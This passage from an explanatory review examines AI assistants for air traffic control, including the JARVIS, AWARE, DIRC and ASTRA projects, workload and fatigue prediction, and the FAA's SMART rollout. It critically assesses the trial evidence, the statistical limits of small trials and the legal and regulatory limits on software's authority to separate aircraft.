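Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, leads JARVIS. According to CORDIS, the project is developing assistants for pilots, airports and controllers. The controllers' assistant is also meant to forecast traffic and correct errors in flight plans, but the 2025 trials covered only conflicts.

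ENAC (2025), the French civil aviation university that hosted the trials, describes two programs that work together. TESLA, from Airbus Defence and Space, predicts flight paths, finds conflicts and checks alternative clearances. CORA then ranks TESLA's proposals. Suppose TESLA finds that a left turn, a right turn and a descent would all resolve a conflict. One version of CORA, which uses expert judgement, might rank the descent first because it disturbs the route least. The other version, which learned from controllers' decisions, might rank the right turn first because most controllers chose it in similar traffic.

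This design limits the harm machine learning can do. If the learned ranking is poor, the controller gets an awkward solution first, but TESLA has still checked it for conflicts.

The learned version depends on whose decisions it copies. ENAC's *JARVIS (SESAR 3 Research Project)* (2024) describes a first set of training data collected in a simulator between May and July 2024, with both students and qualified controllers taking part. Unless the developers separated the two groups, the program may have learned some habits that experienced controllers do not share.

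The trial compared three conditions: TESLA alone, TESLA with the expert ranking, and TESLA with the learned ranking. Unmanned Airspace reports that eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, took part over three days, and that software played the pilots and the neighbouring sectors. It describes the first condition as conflict detection only, but ENAC describes it as "only TESLA features", which could include TESLA's own unranked solutions. If the first condition included those solutions, the trial measures only the value of ranking advice; otherwise it measures the value of getting advice at all.

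ENAC (2025) initially called a session on 3–7 March 2025 the first validation session. Later that month, it described that session as a dry run and gave 24–28 March as the dates of the first real-time validation session. Unmanned Airspace's description closely matches ENAC's notice about the earlier session, so the eight controllers may have taken part in the dry run. ENAC planned another session for May with additional controllers.

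None of these announcements gives results, though ENAC promised them by the end of 2025 and CORDIS now lists a validation report for the controllers' assistant among the project's published documents. The announcements give no reason to think controllers did better with the learned ranking than with the expert one, or better with either ranking than with TESLA alone. MAHALO's mixed results on strategic conformance give no strong reason to expect a large difference.

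### AWARE: building a picture of the traffic

AWARE's assistant stores its information in a knowledge graph, a network of facts and the links between them. For example, the graph might link a flight to its next waypoint, and the waypoint to the sector that contains it. The assistant can follow these links to work out that sending the flight straight to that waypoint needs the neighbouring controller's agreement.

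The project's assistant is also meant to work out what the controller is trying to do. CORDIS describes a plan to track the controller's gaze and use of the workstation. With this information, the assistant could hold back an alert about two aircraft the controller has just compared. But controllers can look straight at a conflict and overlook it, which is one reason short-term conflict alerts exist.

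The part that resolves conflicts involves no machine learning. Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*, describe how it works:

1. It compares predicted flight paths up to 15 minutes ahead. It flags a conflict if two aircraft will pass within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other, and a "situation of interest" if they will pass within 10 miles and 1,000 feet.
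2. From ten minutes before the closest approach, it tries a fixed set of manoeuvres on each aircraft. These are a climb to the planned level, a shortcut to a later waypoint, a temporary change of 1,000 or 2,000 feet, and a delay or pause in a climb or descent.
3. It simulates each manoeuvre three times, starting immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds. A manoeuvre passes only if all three versions are free of conflict.
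4. It ranks the manoeuvres that pass, first by safety and the number of further instructions they need, then by efficiency, and shows the best one.

To find the closest approach, the program adds the horizontal distance in miles to the vertical distance, counting 1,000 feet as 5 miles. If it tests for conflicts only at the closest approach, it could miss some. Suppose one aircraft descends through another's level when they are 6 miles apart, and half a minute later is 900 feet lower and 4.5 miles away. The first moment scores 6 and the second scores 9 (4.5 + 4.5), so the program treats the first as the closest approach, although only the second is a loss of separation. If it tested only the first moment, it would classify the pair as a situation of interest rather than a conflict.

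Pérez-Castán and colleagues give an example from recorded Swiss traffic, with entry times changed to create conflicts. Aircraft A is cruising at 37,000 feet. Aircraft B is descending from 39,000 feet to A's level and will pass 1.5 miles from A in two minutes. Aircraft C is cruising at 38,000 feet.

| Manoeuvre | Result |
|---|---|
| A flies direct to its second or third waypoint | Clear |
| A climbs 1,000 or 2,000 feet | Conflict with C |
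| B flies direct to its second or third waypoint | Conflict with C |
| B descends by 1,000 feet | Conflict with C |
| B descends by 2,000 feet | Conflict with A |
| B levels off | Conflict with C |

The program took one to two seconds to choose the second waypoint for A, which would change the route less than the third would. But both waypoints lie in the next sector, so the controller would have to coordinate with a colleague less than two minutes before the aircraft meet. Most controllers would probably consider turning one of the aircraft, but this version of the program cannot propose headings or speed changes.

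### What AWARE's assistant may do

In advisory mode, the controller decides whether to use the solution and remains responsible for everything. In execution mode, the assistant carries out the solution itself. Pérez-Castán and colleagues say in one place that it acts after informing the controller for a set period, initially 30 seconds, and in another that it acts only if the controller accepts.

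These are steps six and five on the ten-step scale of automation. They differ most when the controller is too busy to look at the message, because at step six the aircraft turns anyway, while at step five nothing happens and the conflict remains. The paper leaves the details of both modes to later work.

The waiting period can also delay a turn beyond what the safety check covers, because the latest manoeuvre the program simulates starts after 30 seconds. If the assistant sends the instruction at that point, the pilot still has to read it and act. Simulating a longer delay would fix this, but fewer solutions would then pass.

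### What controllers told the AWARE researchers

Controllers saw the tool at the Malmö control centre in November 2025. It showed its chosen manoeuvre in a small window beside the aircraft's label, and the controller could left-click to accept or right-click to cancel. The researchers then interviewed nine controllers from several air navigation service providers. Their findings, published in February 2026, consist only of participants' opinions, with no performance measurements or statistical tests.

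The most useful comments described mismatches between the tool and how controllers work. Controllers usually prefer to start with headings, shortcuts or speed changes and treat level changes as more intrusive. The tool could not use headings or speeds, and ranked a climb to the planned level above a shortcut. In airspace without fixed routes, controllers often avoid shortcuts because these can take an aircraft into a different centre's area than its flight plan specifies. That objection could apply to the tool's solution in the Swiss example.

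Local rules vary too. Controllers described neighbouring sectors with minimum spacings of 3, 5, 8, 10 or 20 miles, and unwritten agreements. They also add their own buffers, typically 2 to 5 miles en route. In one example, advice would make two aircraft cross 7 miles apart. This meets the separation standard, but a controller who finds it uncomfortable will watch the pair until they have passed, so the advice adds work.

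Most of the controllers wanted an assistant that advises, mainly because they would remain responsible for the result. They wanted to see its reasons early enough to check them, and they wanted a way to test their own ideas. Many wanted several options in quiet periods, while some would accept a single one when busy. They thought execution mode would be useful mainly as a last resort, just before the short-term conflict alert, when a controller has no time to act. Erzberger and Heere proposed a similar role for TSAFE.

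Pérez-Castán and colleagues conclude that the feedback confirms the direction of their design. The feedback does support showing reasons and leaving the decision to the controller. But the project also aims to reduce workload, and nine interviews cannot show that the tool does this, especially when some of the comments describe how it could increase workload. The University of Zagreb, which coordinates AWARE, lists attention tracking and human-in-the-loop simulations among the project's key results, but the Malmö interviews concern only the conflict tool.

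### DIRC: one controller and a digital colleague

DLR developed DIRC, the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller, in the LOKI project. *LOKI* (Bruder, 2024) dates the project from April 2022 to March 2026 and describes workshops in 2023 and 2024 that compared DIRC with its requirements. DLR calls DIRC AI-based but does not specify in its announcements which parts learn from data.

DIRC is meant to let one person run a sector that normally needs a tactical and a planning controller. Centres already do this when traffic is light. In earlier DLR simulations, a single controller with support tools handled up to 80 percent of a sector's declared capacity, the traffic limit set for it. But the number of new tools increased the controller's workload. So DLR gave some of the work to software that can instruct aircraft directly and handle the flights it is able to manage.

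According to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), the controller and DIRC coordinate which tasks each will take, so the division of work is not fixed. This resembles ARGOS at its second level, and mixed conflicts would cause the same difficulty as in ARGOS.

DLR reports that controllers and DIRC together managed up to 25 percent more traffic than a sector's current maximum. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* says the figure comes from exercises in which European controllers handled this traffic "safely and efficiently". Neither announcement gives the number of controllers, the length of the runs, the measures of safety or any statistical test.

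"Up to" also means 125 percent was the highest level. A declared capacity normally includes some reserve, and two experienced controllers without DIRC might also manage 125 percent for the length of a simulation. The announcements include no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of the extra traffic DIRC made possible.

If DIRC failed at that level, the controller would be left to handle 50 flights an hour alone in a sector with a declared capacity of 40. The earlier simulations with one controller went up to 32, and those controllers had been in charge of every flight from the start. DLR would need to show that a controller can safely reduce the traffic after a failure, as NASA would have had to do for the Autoresolver.

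LOKI's recommendations are more modest than its capacity figure. DLR found that trust depends on more than a system's performance, so it recommends explaining clearly what the system can and cannot do, providing suitable training, and introducing new functions gradually. The FAA's experience with TBFM supports the advice on training. But trust is useful only if the system is trustworthy, and these measures alone would not show whether DIRC is.

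### What small trials can detect

Suppose eight controllers each try two kinds of advice, and the researchers count how many work faster with the first. If the advice makes no difference, each controller is equally likely to be faster with either. The chance that at least seven of the eight favour the same kind is:

2 × (8 + 1)/2⁸ ≈ 7%

This misses the usual 5 percent threshold, so only a unanimous result would be statistically significant. If the first kind is better for 80 percent of controllers, all eight will favour it only 17 percent of the time (0.8⁸), so the trial will usually miss a fairly large advantage. With 32 controllers, the number whose data MAHALO analysed, 23 favouring it would be enough for significance, and the trial would detect the same advantage about nine times in ten. Tests that also use the size of each difference are more sensitive, but with eight people they can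 reliably detect only large effects.

If eight controllers split three days equally among three conditions, each gets at most a day with any version, and so little practice can hide a benefit. Controllers may also improve as they get used to the simulator, which favours whichever version comes last and can create a false benefit. Researchers can vary the order, but three conditions have six possible orders, and eight people cannot be divided evenly among them.

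Automated pilots make the task easier, as in the JARVIS trial. Unless researchers program them otherwise, they answer at once, never mishear and never ask for a different level. Automated neighbouring sectors can also agree to every request. AWARE's solution in the Swiss example would look better in such a simulator than in a control centre, where the neighbouring sector's controller might be on another call.

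The organisations that ran these trials were also developing the assistants. This is normal at an early stage, when the aim is to find faults, and the AWARE team published many criticisms of its own tool. This overlap matters more for a favourable claim such as DLR's, which outsiders cannot check without the method and the data.

Safety is the hardest thing to measure. Suppose eight controllers each worked six hours with an assistant and never lost separation. By the same calculation as for the learning agents, the true rate could be as high as one loss every 16 hours (48 ÷ 3). At that rate, a centre with ten sectors open around the clock would have 15 losses a day.

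## Measuring and predicting controller workload

AWARE and DIRC are both meant to relieve controllers of work, but researchers cannot observe a controller's workload directly, so they infer it from ratings, behaviour or signals from the body. Control centres also need to predict workload so that a supervisor who expects a sector to become too busy can split the sector, or ask for fewer aircraft, before the traffic arrives.

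### Traffic, complexity, workload and performance

Traffic count is the number of aircraft in a sector. Complexity is how difficult those aircraft are to handle, which depends largely on how their paths interact. Workload is the effort a particular controller has to make, and performance is the result, such as losses of separation or flight delays.

Workload depends on more than the number of aircraft. Some of the earlier research reviewed in *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that even a few aircraft can overload a controller if they interact in complicated ways. Controllers also change their methods as traffic builds. A busy controller may stop offering shortcuts and instead separate aircraft by altitude, which needs less monitoring. Workload then rises less than traffic, but the aircraft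 fly less efficiently.

A moderate workload is also no guarantee of safety, as NASA found in 2007 when participants handled double traffic without the resolver's advice.

### How researchers measure workload

| Measure | What researchers record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings during the task | A number, often from 1 to 7, every few minutes | Interrupts controllers, who may answer late when they are busiest |
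| Questionnaire afterwards | A score such as the NASA-TLX, from 0 to 100 | One score for a whole session hides short peaks |
| Radio time and actions | Seconds of speech, clearances, mouse clicks | Misses silent planning and monitoring |
| Eye movements | Where the controller looks, blinks, pupil size | Looking at an aircraft is not the same as thinking about it, and screen brightness changes the pupil |
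| Heart rate | Beats per minute and their variability | Also responds to speech, movement and stress |
| Brain signals | Electrical activity at the scalp, or EEG | Needs electrodes and calibration, and speech and movement disturb it |

Workload measures can give conflicting results. A controller who silently works out one awkward conflict will spend little time on the radio but may rate the workload as high.

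Controllers also find it hard to rate complexity separately from workload while they are handling traffic. Some researchers therefore ask them to rate still pictures, as in the Maastricht study of basic and non-basic flights. This measures complexity more cleanly but leaves out time pressure, which accounts for much of a controller's workload.

### Dynamic density

In the late 1990s American researchers proposed a measure called dynamic density, which adds up features of the traffic and gives each a weight:

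D = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature, such as the number of aircraft or the number changing level. To find the weights w, researchers record traffic while controllers rate their workload, then use ordinary linear regression to choose the weights that minimise the sum of (r − D)² over all the ratings r.

Suppose two sectors, East and West, each have 12 aircraft. Most of East's are cruising, while most of West's are climbing or descending. The weights in this example are invented and include a constant, w₀, of 0.5.

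| Feature | Weight | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.2 | 12 | 12 |
| Aircraft climbing or descending | 0.15 | 2 | 8 |
| Pairs predicted to pass within 10 miles | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| **Score** | | **3.6** | **5.7** |

West's controller is near the top of the seven-point workload scale and East's is near the middle, but a supervisor who saw only the traffic count would consider the two sectors equally busy.

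Aircraft count is still the best single predictor of controller workload. Pang and colleagues report that workload ratings rose linearly with the number of aircraft in one set of American simulations, and that researchers generally regard the count as the most important factor. In other regression studies, complexity features improved the prediction, and airspace features helped when a model had to cover several sectors.

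It is much harder to tell which features matter, because they tend to rise and fall together. East and West each have exactly twice as many climbing or descending aircraft as close pairs. If that were true throughout the data, weights of 0.35 for level changes and zero for close pairs would fit just as well, giving the same scores of 3.6 and 5.7. But for a third sector with 12 aircraft, eight of them climbing and no close pairs, the original weights give 4.1 and the alternative weights give 5.7. A model that fits the data it was built on can therefore predict workload poorly when the traffic mix is different.

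The relationship between traffic and workload may also not be linear. Twelve aircraft form 66 pairs and 24 form 276, so doubling the traffic more than quadruples the number of pairs a controller might have to compare. Pang and colleagues add that dynamic density ignores controllers' mental capacity and plans. The score is the same whether a controller has already decided how to separate two aircraft or has only just noticed them, although the second situation is more demanding.

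### What machine learning added

Gianazza avoided ratings by training models on records of when control centres split and merged sectors. Supervisors usually split a sector when its controllers are getting too busy and merge it with a neighbour when they have little to do. The records therefore label traffic as high, normal or low workload, and a centre's archives contain far more of these labels than any simulation could produce.

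Pang and colleagues report that Gianazza's models (2017) reached an F1 score of over 0.9. If p is the share of a model's warnings that are right and r is the share of real cases it catches, then:

F1 = 2pr/(p + r)

With precision and recall both at 0.9, a model would identify 90 of 100 busy periods and give ten false warnings. This is a good result, but it measures how well the model predicts supervisors' decisions, which don't depend only on workload. A supervisor may leave a busy sector whole because no controller is free, or split a quiet one to train somebody. If a centre habitually splits its sectors too late, a model trained on its records will also warn too late.

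Pang and colleagues asked retired controllers from American approach facilities to work three 25-minute scenarios based on Phoenix and rate their workload from 1 to 7. The scenarios were a baseline, a busier one, and a busy one with unusual events such as a runway change or a communication error. Because the ratings were sparse, the researchers paired each one with a window of the traffic that preceded it.

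One workload model represents traffic as a graph, with aircraft as points connected by lines, and follows how the graph changes over time. It predicted workload ratings more accurately than either regression on hand-designed features or a graph network that ignored changes over time. Besides traffic density, information about how close aircraft came to each other improved its predictions.

The researchers then had the model give a set of likely ratings, such as "4 or 5", instead of one. The method, conformal prediction, uses the model's errors on held-out data to calculate how large the sets must be to contain the true rating, say, 90 percent of the time. Pang and colleagues describe this as a boost to accuracy, but that overstates the benefit, since a set that runs from 1 to 7 always contains the true rating. The sets are mainly useful as a warning, because a supervisor who sees "2 to 6"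 knows that the prediction is very uncertain, at least if the traffic resembles the calibration data.

Project Bluebird researchers Henderson, De Ath and Pepper (2026) argue in *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* that the load models supervisors use today can miss details of the coming traffic. Their program forecasts, up to 45 minutes ahead, how many pairs of aircraft in the London Middle sector will be relevant to each other. They adapted an existing algorithm and raised its F1 score by 0.15, to 0.84. Their forecast also tracked actual interactions between aircraft more closely than a standard forecast of traffic volume did.

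A count of relevant pairs is easier to check than a rating, because a supervisor can look at the pairs. But controllers partly disagree about which pairs are relevant, as those in the Maastricht study did.

### Switching help on with brain signals

A workload forecast gives a supervisor time to act, whereas Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, used an estimate of the controller's current workload to change the display immediately. This type of adaptive automation provides help only when the controller seems to need it. A critical event or a drop in performance could also trigger the change, but brain signals are available continuously and require no extra action from the controller.

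Twelve students took part, all finishing three years of controller training at ENAC. Each wore nine electrodes that recorded two kinds of brain wave. As a task gets harder, theta waves at the front of the head tend to strengthen and alpha waves further back tend to weaken. The system worked as follows:

1. Each student first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic. A program found the weighted sum of theta and alpha power that best told the two apart for that student.
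2. In the main runs, the program recalculated this sum several times a second and averaged it over 30 seconds.
3. When the average rose above the student's own threshold, the display changed. When it fell back, the display returned to normal.

The changed display hid non-critical alerts and aircraft that would not enter the sector. It highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio and drew a shrinking box around aircraft in a short-term conflict alert. The software did not propose or issue clearances.

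Each student worked two comparable 15-minute runs in random order, one with the switching enabled and one without. The first five minutes of each run were easy and the last five were hard. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect.

| Finding | p-value |
|---|---|
| The display switched more often in the hard part than in the easy part | 0.04 |
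| In the hard part, the brain index was lower with switching | 0.04 |
| Students used the interface faster with switching | 0.045 |
| Students rated their workload lower with switching (NASA-TLX) | 0.068 |

The last result misses the usual threshold of 0.05, although Aricò and colleagues cite it as confirmation. The questionnaire covered the whole run, including the easy part, which may have hidden a real difference. But the other three results only just meet the threshold. The researchers ran seven tests, and a common correction for that many requires a p-value below about 0.007, which none of them reached.

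The trial also could not show that brain signals were needed. Traffic made the hard part difficult, so a rule that changed the display at, say, ten aircraft might have worked as well. Aricò and colleagues suggest that permanent help could leave controllers with too little to do, but they did not test keeping the new display on throughout.

False triggers are another concern. On the calibration data, the program correctly distinguished easy traffic from hard 75 percent of the time. If it were that accurate for both high and low workload, and workload were high a fifth of the time, only 43 percent of its "high" readings would be right (0.15 ÷ 0.35). Averaging over 30 seconds should improve on this, but the program would still sometimes provide help when the controller didn't need it. That help includes hiding aircraft, and a hidden aircraft could become relevant if a neighbouring controller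 turned it towards the sector.

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié and Kebir, 2026) describes a more recent adaptive assistant that is restricted to supporting tasks and displays who is responsible for each task. Veyrié and Kebir held workshops with expert controllers to decide what the assistant could take on, how early it should show its next action, and when control should pass between it and the controller. The timing matters because an assistant that takes a task in a busy minute and returns it in the next adds two handovers to the controller's work. Workshops can identify such problems, but measuring whether the assistant reduces workload requires a trial.

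### ASTRA: reducing complexity an hour ahead

ASTRA, a SESAR project whose partners include the University of Malta and the Swiss provider Skyguide, tries to prevent high workload from arising. Its users are flow managers, who regulate the traffic entering sectors and do not separate aircraft. They have traditionally judged a sector by how many aircraft it will contain. CORDIS's *AI-enabled tactical FMP hotspot prediction and resolution* describes how ASTRA goes further:

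1. It predicts each flight's path up to an hour ahead from its last known position and flight plan.
2. For each moment in that hour, it groups flights that are likely to affect each other, and follows the groups over time.
3. It scores each group on several measures of complexity, converts them to percentages, and combines them with a statistical model.
4. For groups with high scores, called hotspots, a reinforcement learning agent picks an aircraft and proposes a new route, level or speed.

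The flow manager can simulate a proposal and see how it would change the score before choosing it.

In *A machine learning framework for predicting and resolving complex tactical air traffic*, De Bortoli, Koopman and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on thousands of hotspots from historical traffic. Three could each use only one kind of instruction: speed changes, level changes or direct routes. The fourth could use all three kinds and resolved the largest share of hotspots, but the level-change agent performed best overall. On some measures, the agents did worse on more complex hotspots, where a flow manager would most want help.

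In *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction*, Gauci, Koopman and colleagues (2026) then tested ASTRA with flow managers, controllers and controllers' supervisors in a series of real-time simulations of busy en route airspace. They planned to compare runs with and without ASTRA. They report that its solutions reduced controllers' workload, increased capacity and safety, and in most cases lowered fuel burn. Participants liked the concept and the display, but wanted better coordination, closer integration with existing tools and more realistic scenarios.

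The abstract gives no figures for these effects, so it is much better evidence for their direction than for their size. The simulations are also limited as evidence about real traffic, given the call for more realism. In a forecast made an hour ahead, a flight that leaves five minutes late and flies at 480 knots will be 40 nautical miles behind its predicted position, and a hotspot may form somewhere else or not at all. The developers aimed to reach the second of nine technology readiness levels by the end of the project, which is still early research.

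According to *AI-Enabled Tactical FMP Hotspot Prediction and Resolution (ASTRA)* (2025), the project's advisers had also worried that flow managers would have more coordination to do, so some of the controllers' workload might move to them. They had raised the risk of a "domino effect" too, in which resolving one hotspot creates another. In the earlier example, suppose a flow manager keeps one climbing flight below West, which also removes two close pairs from the sector. West's score falls by 1.15, to 4.55. But if the flight then passes close to three aircraft in the sector below, that sector's score rises by 1.4. A fair trial therefore has to measure the flow manager's workload as well as the workload in every affected sector.

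### Acting on the predictions

Any model trained on ratings reproduces their faults. If two controllers rate the same traffic 4 and 6, a model that predicts 5 is wrong about both, and more data about the traffic will not help. The model could learn individual controllers' habits, as the brain-signal system did, but this requires records on each one.

It is also doubtful that a model trained in one sector will work in another. A model trained on a few Phoenix approach procedures has no training data on aircraft crossing at cruising level. De Bortoli and colleagues account for differences between sectors by scoring each hotspot against its own sector's history. This makes sense for finding unusual traffic, but a score of 80 percent in a quiet sector may not mean as much work as 80 percent in a busy one.

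Predictions also affect the data that developers later use to check them. If a model warns of overload and the supervisor splits the sector, the overload never happens, and the warning looks false. If developers retrain the model on such cases without recording the supervisor's action, it will learn to stop giving useful warnings.

A model used to choose how to divide airspace may only need to rank the options correctly. datascience.aero's *SafeTeam’s Approach to Managing Air Traffic Complexity* describes a tool, built by the European SafeTeam project, that compares sector layouts by how evenly they spread complexity. If one layout gives two sectors scores of 30 and 90, and another gives both 60, the averages are equal, but the second has no overloaded sector. Even if every score were ten points too high, the second layout would still be better.

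Most of these tools detect overload, but performance also suffers when people have too little to do, so a supervisor who merges quiet sectors may improve safety as well as save staff. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) combined brain signals with eye tracking to adapt automation to controllers' vigilance. A controller whose attention is drifting probably needs more involvement rather than more help, which is nearly the opposite of the response in Aricò's trial.

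### Fatigue indices and the monitoring of controllers

Some control centres already use such estimates. Austro Control, Austria's air navigation service provider, computes performance and fatigue risk indices from live data to help with staffing and sector management, according to CANSO's *Automate to illuminate*. Newer indicators of this kind combine traffic complexity, the time of day, the controller's recent workload, the time since the last break and how long the controller has been at the desk, none of which requires a sensor on the controller's body.

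The time since a controller's last break matters because the effect of complexity changes over a shift. Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink, who leads human performance management at Austro Control, says its studies found that complex tasks sharpen controllers' focus at first, but increase fatigue and the risk of error if they continue without adequate breaks. A supervisor may therefore need to make different decisions for two controllers with identical traffic if one has worked longer without a break.

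This is a provider's description of its own system, and it gives no figures on how well the indices predict errors. Trampitsch-Vink also says that forecasts of complexity and human performance are still in shadow trials or early operation at only a few providers. She wants such tools to display how reliable their data are, so that supervisors know when to overrule them.

A fatigue warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. A supervisor who has no relief controller to call on can only reduce the traffic. In July 2026 two Qantas aircraft nearly collided at Sydney airport. Reuters reported, from internal records and a call recording, that several of the controllers on duty had been flagged as at high risk of fatigue (Oladipo (2026), in *Sydney airport near-miss involved controllers flagged as high-fatigue risk, records show*). That alone does not show that fatigue contributed. If a third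 of controllers are flagged on an ordinary day, about two of every six on duty during an incident would be flagged by chance.

The case also shows why controllers may object to monitoring, since records made to manage risk can become evidence about individuals. Brain and heart signals are even more sensitive because they may reveal medical problems that could lead to a controller losing their licence. Pang and colleagues left body data out of their model because they thought privacy concerns and regulation made collecting such data in real time very unlikely in the near future. Cameras that detect drowsiness need no electrodes but raise similar objections.

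Jobs are another concern. ASTRA's advisers thought centres could roster controllers more efficiently once they trusted its predictions, which may mean fewer controllers on a shift and less spare capacity when a prediction is wrong. Trampitsch-Vink recommends transparent policies, clear limits on use and involving controllers in the design. A provider could, for example, bar managers from using workload data in appraisals or discipline. This would protect the accuracy of the data as well as the staff, because controllers who expect high workload ratings to count against them will give lower ones, and a model trained on those ratings will underestimate their workload.

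## Who may separate aircraft: the limits on software's authority

The FAA began using an AI-supported planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington in September 2026 and extended it nationwide seven weeks later. SMART forecasts congestion and proposes changes to routes and schedules. Like ASTRA, it serves people who manage traffic flow, and controllers remain responsible for separation.

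### How SMART's advice reaches controllers

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion hours or days ahead. The FAA says that the tool does not control aircraft and that staff must review its recommendations (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*).

*Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that specialists near Washington analyse the data and send recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers around the country. Local facilities and the airline can each decline a new route, according to *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (Hurt, 2026). This arrangement is step four on the ten-step scale of automation.

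The FAA mainly argues that it reacts to bottlenecks it could predict. Its staff have had to collect weather and capacity data from separate systems, using many screens and spreadsheets, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The agency also closes airspace around storms in large rectangles, although storms are irregularly shaped and often have gaps that aircraft could fly through. SMART is meant to find those gaps.

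The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights during the initial test around Washington, saving each an average of 10 minutes and 80 gallons of fuel, or 30 hours and 14,400 gallons in total. It is unclear how the agency calculated these savings, and 180 flights is a very small number compared with the more than 40,000 it handles each day. Delta told Hurt that on 4 November FAA facilities around Atlanta accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86 percent. Staff evidently found most of the advice usable that day, but the figure does not show whether they would have noticed bad advice.

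Bad advice from SMART could still make a controller's job harder. Suppose it sends 12 flights an hour through a gap between two storms, and the gap closes 20 minutes earlier than forecast. About four aircraft will already be on their way, and a controller will have to reroute each one at short notice, perhaps through a sector that is already busy.

### Lawmakers, experts and the controllers' union

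On the day the FAA launched its AI system, Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, called for its suspension (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*, 2026). Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, eased some of Beyer's worries. But a week later Beyer helped lead a congressional letter calling for a pause.

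In the letter, released by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), the signatories say they had seen no safety evaluations or test reports. Several sources had told them that frontline staff heard about the launch only days ahead, or not at all. If so, the FAA has repeated a mistake it made with TBFM.

Other House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, to examine SMART. They worried it might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is mainly a fault of language models, and the FAA's public descriptions do not make clear whether SMART uses one. A forecasting program can also be wrong, but the FAA can compare its forecasts with the traffic and weather that followed, and publishing that comparison would answer much of the criticism.

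Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, told Ortutay and Funk that the agency needs a way to verify SMART's output before it reaches controllers. Phillip Buckendorf, who heads SMART's developer, Air Space Intelligence, said of the system's human users, "They make the decision, they are the decider, they are the judge."

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, opposes letting software separate aircraft. "Humans will separate airplanes," its president, Nick Daniels, said in April 2026, as AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* reports. Daniels did not reject software for planning, and added that controllers had lacked a system to help manage the airspace "before the day even begins". Some unions have also warned that the modernisation should not reduce jobs, according to Hurt.

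### The November ground stop

On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 of its en route centres. Three days later a network failure spread across 17 of them, and the government stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours.

Officials and Air Space Intelligence said SMART had nothing to do with the November ground stop, and the evidence so far supports them. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris, the FAA's network contractor, blamed two incompatible types of router for flooding the network with messages. The network stabilised once L3Harris had blocked two sites, in Texas and Arkansas. According to *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Chappell, 2026), Bedford told a House committee on 1 December that a contractor had triggered the failure while trying to solve a network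 problem. The FAA's public account, dated 15 November, listed the root cause as still under investigation.

There seems to be no report that the FAA has since withdrawn or restricted SMART. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 24 November that House Democrats had asked for details of its safety testing, staff training and oversight.

### What the law requires

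In the United States, FAA rules require controllers to give first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts. These rules are written for people, who need an FAA credential and a rating for the facility where they work. A computer can send a controller's clearance by data link, but the controller remains responsible for it.

European Union law requires controllers to hold a licence, with an endorsement for the unit and sectors they work. The United Kingdom kept most of these rules when it left the EU. The UK's Transport Act 2000 also requires the licensed company, part of NATS, to provide and maintain a safe system.

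None of these systems makes controllers responsible for separation in every case. In good visibility, a controller can often let a pilot keep clear of another aircraft by sight. TCAS is a closer precedent for software. American regulations allow a pilot to depart from a clearance to follow a TCAS resolution advisory. Under ICAO's procedures, the controller is then not responsible for separating that aircraft from any others the manoeuvre affects until the pilot has returned to the clearance or accepted a new one.

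The rules for TCAS show that the law can relieve a controller of responsibility when software acts. They specify when that responsibility ends and resumes, but TCAS acts only in an emergency, for about a minute or less. A program that separated aircraft all day would need equally clear limits. ARGOS, for example, would need a rule for a conflict between one of its flights and one of the controller's.

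### Europe's three levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI tools into three levels, each with two parts, by how much authority the person keeps.

| EASA level | What the software does | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, 1B | Supplies information (1A) or helps a person choose (1B) | JARVIS's ranked solutions |
| 2A | Decides and acts under a person's direction | AWARE's assistant, if it acts only after the controller accepts |
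| 2B | Decides and acts while a person supervises and can step in | ARGOS, handling assigned flights |
| 3A | Acts alone, but can alert a person, who may then override it | ARGOS, handling all flights and warning of difficult ones |
| 3B | Acts alone, without supervision | ARGOS, once no controller monitors it |

The examples are approximate, because EASA has not published a classification of these tools and some of them contain little or no machine learning. EASA's levels also differ from the four levels that de Rooij describes for ARGOS. A program can change level without changes to its code. ARGOS is at 2B if a controller watches its flights throughout, and at 3A if the controller looks at them only after a warning.

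EASA's 2024 guidance covers levels 1 and 2 and leaves level 3 for later. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, so the developer of an agent that learned by trial and error would have less guidance on what evidence to provide, even if the agent only gave advice. In November 2025 the agency proposed turning much of the guidance into formal specifications.

### What approval each kind of tool would need

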